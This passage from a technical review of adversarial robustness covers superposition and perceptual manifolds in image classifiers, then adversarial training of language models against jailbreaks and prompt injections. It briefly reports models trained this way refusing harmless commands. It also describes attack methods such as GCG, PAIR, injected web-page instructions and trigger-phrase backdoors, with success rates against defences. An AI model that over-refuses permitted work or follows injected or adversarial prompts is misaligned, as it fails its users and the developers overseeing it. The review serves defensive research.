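Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has a share of 70% and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must overlap.

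They used PGD training on several architectures and on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The direction of the effect depended on how hard the task was and how much room the network had:

- With only two classes to tell apart, effective features rose to as much as twice their original number.
- With ten classes, they fell by up to 60%.
- On MNIST, one-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.
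- In a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and deeper layers gained many.

Bereska and colleagues attribute this to capacity. In their account, a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some features. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, who used the same architecture on a much harder task with a thousand classes. The two teams also measured different things, and the estimated number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, so only comparisons made with the same settings are reliable.

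Adding features creates more overlap only if the layer has more features than neurons, which may not be true of a wide network on an easy task. Still, the simple version of the hypothesis predicts that adversarial training will reduce superposition everywhere. The CIFAR-10 result is particularly hard to reconcile with this prediction, because the deeper layers of a standard network gained features while the network became more robust.

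### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

If attackers exploit overlaps, the directions inside a network should predict which perturbations work. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025). They used the last layer of a classifier, where the features are known. Each class c has a direction w_c, and its score is the projection of the layer's activations onto that direction. Superposition is common in this layer. For example, a ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions.

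Their toy classifier receives evidence for k classes, compresses it into m dimensions and has to say which class has the most evidence. Let vᵢ be the direction in which the network stores input i. To move the answer from class 1 to class 2 with a small l_2 perturbation, the attacker should change input i in proportion to

vᵢ · (w₂ − w₁).

If the three directions from the earlier example represent three classes, input 3 overlaps equally with classes 1 and 2, so the formula gives zero and the attacker does not change it. If input 3's direction were (0.71, −0.71) instead, the best changes to the three inputs would be in the ratio −1 to 1 to −1.41. Input 3 would then change the most, although it is evidence for neither of the two classes. A perturbation can therefore look meaningless to a person and still follow a rule. The two arrangements have the same number of features and dimensions, so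 knowing the amount of superposition is not enough to predict the attack.

The perturbations PGD found nearly matched the predicted ones, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where random directions score 0. The overlaps also explained whether attacks on the toy classifier transferred to another network. When the inputs were independent, each training run arranged the features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers made the inputs occur together in a fixed pattern, the arrangements were almost the same each time, and 98% transferred.

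They then varied the number of classes per dimension. With one class per dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true one. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% at one class per dimension to 75.8% at two, 31.0% at three and 11.1% at four. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%.

### The same test on image classifiers

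Stevinson and colleagues also changed superposition in real image classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis had been unable to do. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers and varied its width. Two dimensions force CIFAR-10's ten class directions to overlap heavily, while ten dimensions leave room for all of them. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured against PGD attacks of up to 2/255 in l_∞.

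| Dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predicted the form of the attacks. For each successful attack, the researchers compared the perturbation's effect on the eight classes not directly involved with the effect the overlaps predicted. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. For instance, an attack that made a two-dimensional network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

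The overlaps did not determine whether the attacks succeeded. Cutting the average overlap to a fifth of its original value raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 points, while clean accuracy rose by more than 31 points. The share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack fell from 20% to 15%. The toy classifier would have had no adversarial examples with ten dimensions for ten classes, but these networks still failed on 86% of attacked images at a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit.

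Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that a lack of capacity does not explain the vulnerability. Accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as blur rose along with clean accuracy, whereas robust accuracy stayed low. That argument is sound, but the figures also count against overlap between classes as the main cause. But the experiment changed only the last layer. Features in the twelve transformer layers before it may overlap as much as ever, and an attacker could exploit that overlap instead. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, but that they can also arise without it.

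A related experiment suggests that ordinary training choices affect the overlaps. Weight decay, a standard technique for keeping weights small, can squeeze activations into fewer dimensions even in a wide layer. As weight decay increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation again describes the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

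### The region assigned to each class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the inputs a network assigns to a class rather than the features it stores. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats, but also any noise pattern that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

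They sampled the manifold with a variant of PGD that starts from an image with random pixel values and raises the network's confidence in the chosen class at each step. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but there is no norm bound. The search stops once the confidence passes 90%.

From up to a million such samples per class, they estimated the manifold's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread along. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along direction j, after choosing directions in which they vary independently, the ratio is

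(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

Equal variance in three directions gives 3. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the spread is in one direction.

The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is hardly further away than the nearest. The typical ratio of the two distances in d dimensions is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2 but only 1.035 for d = 20. Reliable estimates of a high dimension need a huge number of samples, so the figures for networks are lower limits.

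| CIFAR-10, out of 3,072 dimensions | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | 20 to 24 |

The gap is even wider for larger images. An ordinary ImageNet network has class manifolds with more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while photographs of a class have about 20. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues defined its manifolds by how closely an image matches a piece of text, and a string of random letters had as large a manifold as "a photo of a bedroom".

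Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have manifolds of lower dimension. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. For a few classes with an especially low dimension, the samples also began to look like the class. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable, and their manifolds had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Almost all other samples looked like noise.

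The relationship is far from proportional. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. Much of the gain in robustness therefore came before some of its manifolds shrank noticeably.

### Distance to the nearest cat

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a manifold with more dimensions fills more of the space of images, so every image is closer to it. They made this precise by treating the manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random among images with D pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

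(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The 6 comes from the variance of the difference between two random pixel values, which is 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, only the part of the gap beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius R counts. R is the root mean square of the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes.

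If the ellipsoid is wide enough for the second part to vanish, the formula gives these distances for CIFAR-10.

| Dimension d | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 1,500 | 262 | 16.2 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 1.4 |

A perturbation of 8/255 in l_∞ has an l_2 size of at most 1.74. The attacker can therefore reach only the ellipsoid in the last row, which has the dimension of an ordinary network's manifold.

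The second part does not always vanish. In a simulation, Salvatore and colleagues drew the half-lengths at random between 6 and 30, which gives an R of about 19.3. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula predicts a squared distance of about 11, but the simulation gave about 50. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, whereas a real ellipsoid's shortest axes leave many points further outside it. A squared distance of 50 means a distance of 7.1, which an attack limited to 8/255 cannot cover. The toy model therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

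It also doesn't explain why robust networks are still vulnerable. Reducing the dimension from 250 to 10 would increase the distance by only 4%, so by this formula the best networks already have nearly all the protection that a low dimension can provide. But Bartoldson's network still loses 20 points of accuracy to perturbations no larger than 1.74. Part of the reason may be that an attack can succeed without reaching the manifold. It only has to make a wrong class the most likely one, which takes much less than 90% confidence.

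The measured distances follow the predicted trend. Gradient ascent from random noise covered a squared distance of about 600 to reach the lowest-dimensional manifolds and almost zero to reach the highest-dimensional ones. For the class "truck", distances from photographs of other classes were slightly shorter than distances from noise, and the two correlated strongly.

### What the dimension measures

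The main evidence is a correlation across existing networks. Nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional manifolds, and almost all the robust ones became robust through adversarial training, which could lower the dimension as a side effect. The study therefore doesn't test whether lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

The sampling method raises another problem. Each sample begins as random noise, which varies about equally in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops as soon as confidence passes 90%. An ordinary network reaches that threshold after a tiny change, so its samples are still mostly the original noise and will have a participation ratio near 3,072. A robust network requires a much larger change, which replaces more of the noise. Dimension and distance may therefore both reflect how easily a small perturbation can make the network confident, which is close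 to the vulnerability that dimension is supposed to explain. Searches that begin from photographs, or that continue well past the threshold, would show how much the result depends on the starting point.

Dimension also differs from size. A ball of radius 0.001 around a single image has all 3,072 dimensions, but it is far from almost every other image. If a network's confidence changes continuously, any image just above the threshold stays above it under small enough changes in every direction. Every such manifold therefore has, strictly speaking, the full 3,072 dimensions. The estimates describe how evenly the samples spread.

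The images that people call cats also extend in every direction, because someone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after slight changes to any of the pixels. The figure of about 10 describes the photographs in a dataset, which are only some of the images people would accept. The threshold further complicates the comparison, because robust CIFAR-10 networks usually give the right class 60% to 70% confidence. Their manifolds therefore leave out most of the photographs they classify correctly, while an ordinary network's manifolds include most of them.

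The observation that ordinary networks confidently label noise as cats still stands. People don't do that, and a network that didn't would be closer to human perception. The theorems on high dimension concerned the number of pixels or the spread of the data, which a designer cannot change, but Salvatore and colleagues point out that training can change the dimension of a network's manifolds.

### Whether the two explanations fit together

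Superposition is a property of a network's internal directions, and the perceptual manifold is a region of its inputs, so both explanations could be true. Superposition might even produce large manifolds. If thousands of unrelated patterns each raise the score for "cat" slightly, a search can combine them in many ways to reach high confidence, and most of the resulting images will look like noise. None of these studies measured both properties in the same networks. The wide networks that gained features under adversarial training would be good ones to measure first. If their manifolds shrank while their superposition grew, the two properties would be at least partly independent.

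The hypotheses imply different changes. To reduce superposition, a designer could widen the layers, penalise overlapping directions during training, or make the network store fewer features. All of these have drawbacks. Storing 100 features without overlap takes 100 dimensions instead of 20, and Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is a primary cause, a robust network has to give up the extra capacity that superposition provides. Simply building larger networks may not help, because Stevinson and colleagues expect larger models to learn more features as well. Gowal's experiments also fit the superposition hypothesis poorly, since extra depth improved robustness more than extra width did, even though it is width that gives a layer more dimensions.

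A designer could shrink the manifolds by training a network to assign low confidence to everything that doesn't look like a natural image. Salvatore and colleagues see the success of generated training images as a step in this direction, because these images tie the network's classes more closely to real data. But a network could learn to assign low confidence to random noise while staying just as vulnerable to small changes in photographs. A lower measured dimension would therefore not be enough evidence of robustness, and researchers would still have to test the network with adaptive attacks.

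As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have made a large network robust by either route. In the closest attempt, Stevinson and colleagues reduced the overlap in the last layer of small image classifiers and gained almost no robustness. A stronger test would reduce overlap in every layer, but researchers first need a reliable way to find and control the features there. Salvatore and colleagues have not tried to train a network with low-dimensional manifolds. That experiment looks more feasible because it needs no list of features, and CIFAR-10 would be large enough for a first attempt.

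## From 2023: The same method applied to language models

Researchers can also use language models to test whether adversarial training protects only against the changes used in training. Attackers manipulate these models in two main ways. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. Early attempts at adversarial training against these attacks did little, partly because there was no obvious equivalent of the norm ball.

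### Restoring a norm ball for text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255 of its range, but can only swap one token for another. The number of swaps is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it.

Searching for an attack also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^10, or about 10^45, ways to add ten tokens to a prompt. A common method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps and then tests them on the model. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) based R2D2 on GCG. R2D2 was the first adversarial training method to make a language model clearly more robust to several attacks, but it needed 2,565 forward passes and five backward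 passes to produce one training example.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the attack to a place where small steps are possible. A model first turns each token v into an embedding E(v), a list of numbers. They let the attacker shift every embedding slightly:

E(vᵢ) + δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for each token i.

They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. The shifted embeddings usually match no token, so nobody could type them. The ε-ball is therefore a tool for training and doesn't describe what a real attacker can do.

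### Training on perturbed embeddings

An attacker who targets an image classifier will usually accept any wrong label, but a jailbreaker wants a particular kind of answer. The training data therefore contain a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ for each harmful request x.

1. Take ten gradient steps to find the perturbation δ that makes ŷ most likely.
2. Hold δ fixed, and update the weights to make y more likely and ŷ less likely.
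3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

If u is an ordinary request and z its answer, the objective is

minimise the average of [ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) ] − the average of log p(z | u).

The whole training run took 299 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes.

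Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them with text attacks not used in training. Average robustness rose for every model. In one of these attacks, PAIR, a second language model keeps rephrasing the request. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against one trained model, compared with 40% for R2D2, but it still often worked on two of the others. Fine-tuning without perturbations gave no robustness, so the gain came from the perturbations.

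The tests used only 40 harmful requests, worded much like the training data. Most requests in that data were direct commands, and the models partly learned to refuse commands. They refused some harmless commands and answered harmful requests phrased as polite questions. The pixel thresholds in the MNIST networks were a similar shortcut.

### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network. If f stands for the layers before that point and g for the layers after it, the objective is

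minimise the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so a small change to the activations there might trigger a failure that would take a long search over inputs to find. They aimed to protect against failures that the developer had not foreseen, and did not assume that an attacker could reach the activations.

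On ImageNet, they tested networks against 18 kinds of attack left out of training. Latent training gave the best balance of clean and robust accuracy, while most runs of ordinary norm-bounded training left the network more vulnerable to these attacks than before. Latent training improved the area under the curve of clean against robust performance by 68% more than input training did. For a text classifier, its lead over embedding perturbations was only 1.1%. They also chose which layer to perturb by comparing clean and robust results, a choice that doesn't arise in input training.

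In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed the perturbations at specific harmful answers. They perturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own l_2 limit, and combined this with embedding-space training. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone, and GCG succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.9%. A general knowledge score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On the older Llama-2 model, the method took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2.

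They also tried to repair five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary fine-tuning without knowledge of the trigger mostly failed. Adding latent perturbations worked much better on all five, which is good evidence that the method can protect against an input missing from training. But the method was sensitive to the choice of layers and perturbation size, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

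### Natural wording defeats both methods

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, used a harder test. They generated natural-sounding prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt when given the answer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B. MixAT adds text attacks to embedding-space training.

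| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Generated prompts | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Perturbed activations | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and perturbed embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

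Hu and colleagues describe two ways adversarial training can fall short. It may miss the worst perturbation near a training prompt, or its prompts may cover too little of what people could write. They argue that earlier methods handled the first problem well but neglected the second. They cite Schmidt's theorem that robust learning needs more data, and their remedy resembles the use of generated images to improve CIFAR-10 networks.

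The experiments support this diagnosis. Raising the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from one to 16 cut the success rate of generated attacks from 54% to 22%. Prompt quality also mattered. At the same rate of refusing harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

The remedy looks better in this test than it might elsewhere, because the strongest attack uses the same generation method as the training data, although the harmful requests come from a different collection. The remedy also lowered the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered, from 66% to 46%, about the same as with embedding perturbations alone.

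Some theoretical work addresses why training on embeddings that match no typeable text helps against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified model that learns from examples in its prompt. The model is trained on perturbed embeddings, then attacked by altering the last few examples. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues (2025) found that training against added text of one length can protect against quadratically longer additions. Under such a rule, doubling the length used in training would quadruple the length covered. Neither result covers attacks that simply reword a request.

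### Training on strong text attacks

Perturbations that took little compute made adversarial training practical, but by October 2026 researchers could practically train on text attacks again. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defended models against prompt injection. In each round, one language model generated eight injections for a training example, a second scored how well they worked on the target model, and the best one became the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the target model was trained on the strongest injection. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 processors.

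They also changed the loss. The usual loss keeps the trained model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the attacked input, where the undefended model often obeys the injection. SecPO instead keeps it close to the undefended model's behaviour on the same input with the injection removed. TRADES similarly compares a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns use attack methods not used in training. The searches made up to 800 attempts per example, and the trained attacker made up to ten.

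| Training | Fixed attacks | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Fixed attacks, usual loss | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Searched attacks, usual loss | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Searched attacks, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

As with the broken image defences, a model that looked almost secure against fixed attacks gave way to nearly every adaptive one.

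The protection also carried over to longer tasks. Chen and colleagues reused the stored attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, and tested it as an agent that uses tools. An attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of 80 tasks, compared with 78.8% when the same model was trained on fixed attacks. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

This is transfer from one method of searching for attacks to another, as when a PGD-trained network holds up under AutoAttack. All the attacks in the table are written instructions placed in text that the model has been told not to trust. The threat model excludes jailbreaks and injections in text wrongly marked as trusted.

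Chen and colleagues also tried training on perturbed embeddings, which needs less computation than training on text attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time against the six versions they tried, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text. For one placement of the embeddings, the version that came closest on security scored 25.9% on a knowledge test, compared with 46.5% for the undefended model. These trials used ten added embeddings and the usual loss, so they don't rule out better versions, but they give some reason to doubt that embedding-space training can substitute for training on every text attack.

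### Swapped words and inserted content

Some language models score text instead of writing an answer. A retriever or reranker scores how relevant a passage is to a search query, and a reward model scores another model's answers during training. An attack on such a model has a clear test of success, because an irrelevant passage should never outrank a relevant one.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) used this to compare training methods across attacks. The table shows the results for rerankers. The first column of figures gives the average number of gradient-guided word swaps an attacker needed to push an irrelevant passage to the top, with failures counted as 512. The second gives the share of cases in which inserting an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score.

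| Trained against | Word swaps needed | Inserted sentence succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 21.1% |
| Simple character and word edits | 106 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 178 | 21.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings (PGD) | 76 | 20.1% |
| Inserted content | 52 | 0.2% |
| All four | 151 | 0.3% |

Training against edits, swaps or perturbed embeddings left the reranker about as easy to fool with inserted sentences as before. Training against insertions almost eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with word swaps. This closely resembles the poor transfer between norms in image models.

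These results only partly match those for image networks. Training reward models against insertions also made them harder to fool with swaps, and helped more than training with embedding perturbations did. Combining the methods had little downside, whereas image networks lost robustness when trained on several norms at once. The combined reranker did nearly as well against both attacks as the rerankers specialized for each, and its average ranking quality rose from 61.5 to 62.4.

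The combined reranker was harder to fool, but an attacker allowed up to 512 swaps still beat it 94.5% of the time. Tamber and colleagues found that a smaller attack budget would have made the models look much safer.

### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first released in 2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured how attack and defence change with model size. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most tasks were classification, such as detecting spam, judging film reviews and checking whether two passwords match, because even small models can do these well. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text.

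Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added 200 attacks to a pool, whether or not they had succeeded, and trained the model on a mixture of clean and attacked texts. After five rounds, attack success rates on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, usually without loss of accuracy on clean text. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation.

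How far the protection spread depended on the change:

- Training on GCG protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time.
- Training on random strings gave small models some protection against GCG and large models less.
- When the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
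- When the attacker moved it to the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection.

The last test had only one training run per model, but the result is striking because the attack itself had not changed. The larger models were also more robust to a moderate move, which gives some reason for optimism about scale.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. For every model size, doubling the defender's computation forced the attacker to less than double theirs. If the slope on a logarithmic plot were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would only double the amount the attacker needs. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

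Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, so if the trend continues, defence could eventually take less compute than attack. That prediction extrapolates from classifiers. It also compares compute the developer spends once, on training, with compute that an attacker using these methods must spend again for each new text.

The image scaling laws predicted a ceiling below 100%, but nobody has yet fitted a comparable ceiling for language models. Scale has taken image models past the 62% ImageNet record on RobustBench. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, cite a network with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples, that reached 71% at the same limit.

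### Reasoning time as a defence

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested a defence that requires no list of attacks, which is to give a reasoning model more time to work through a problem in writing before it answers. They varied this time for two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks in the tests.

In one group of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt that the attacker controlled. In another, it answered questions using web pages that contained injected instructions. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. Accuracy also rose on images perturbed by up to 16/255 in l_∞, but the attacks on those images targeted a different model.

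The improvement was more modest against forty human testers, who needed an average of 11 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other settings succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest.

More reasoning did not help in several cases:

- Where the policy was ambiguous, the attacker could rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. A model can't reason its way to a boundary that nobody has drawn.
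- Some prompts persuaded the model to reason less. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- Within most settings, the 5% of answers with the longest reasoning were more vulnerable than the typical answer. The models sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops.
- An attacker who could set embeddings directly, with no limit on their size, soon succeeded almost every time.

Wu and Xiang (2025) later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer, but only while the attacker cannot see the reasoning. If the attacker can see it, longer reasoning makes the model less robust. Even hidden reasoning can be at risk if the model uses tools while reasoning or an attacker extracts the reasoning.

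*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training, should gain the most. Tests with images fit this prediction, and less robust models also benefit when the attacks are weaker. Reasoning time would then add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

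Results from 2026 show that long reasoning is not enough by itself to stop prompt injections. Chen and colleagues list success rates for strong adaptive injections against several commercial models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed on 100% of tasks with high reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 11.3% with medium reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 14.3% with no reasoning. These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they come from studies with different tasks and attack budgets, and the companies also use other defences. Isolating that effect would require varying the reasoning time of one current model under the same adaptive attack.

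### Where the analogy with images fails

Robustness to one kind of attack also transfers poorly to others in language models, but the cause may differ. In image models, a pattern that resists perturbations bounded in one norm can be fragile to those bounded in another. A language model that refuses a command but answers the polite version has a more ordinary problem, since nobody optimised the polite wording against it. Hu and colleagues found that their natural prompts transferred between models much better than GCG's did. Broader training data should help with failures on natural wording, as it would for any classifier that meets unfamiliar inputs.

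The norm ball also matters less in text. Image researchers keep ε fixed so that they can compare defences or prove that one works. Hu and colleagues put no limit on the size of embedding perturbations and controlled the attack only through the number of steps. A proof of robustness inside an embedding ball would not cover the many harmless-looking prompts outside it.

Success also means something different in the two fields. An image attack counts only if the image's true label stays the same. In a jailbreak, the attacker may change the prompt in any way, and only the answer matters. This avoids disputes about whether the label changed, but someone has to decide which answers are harmful. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human judges often disagreed on this.

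Finally, a developer can tell a language model which part of its input to distrust, whereas the image classifiers in these studies get no such information about their pixels. The SecPO results depend on this separation between trusted and untrusted input. Developers can't use it against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.
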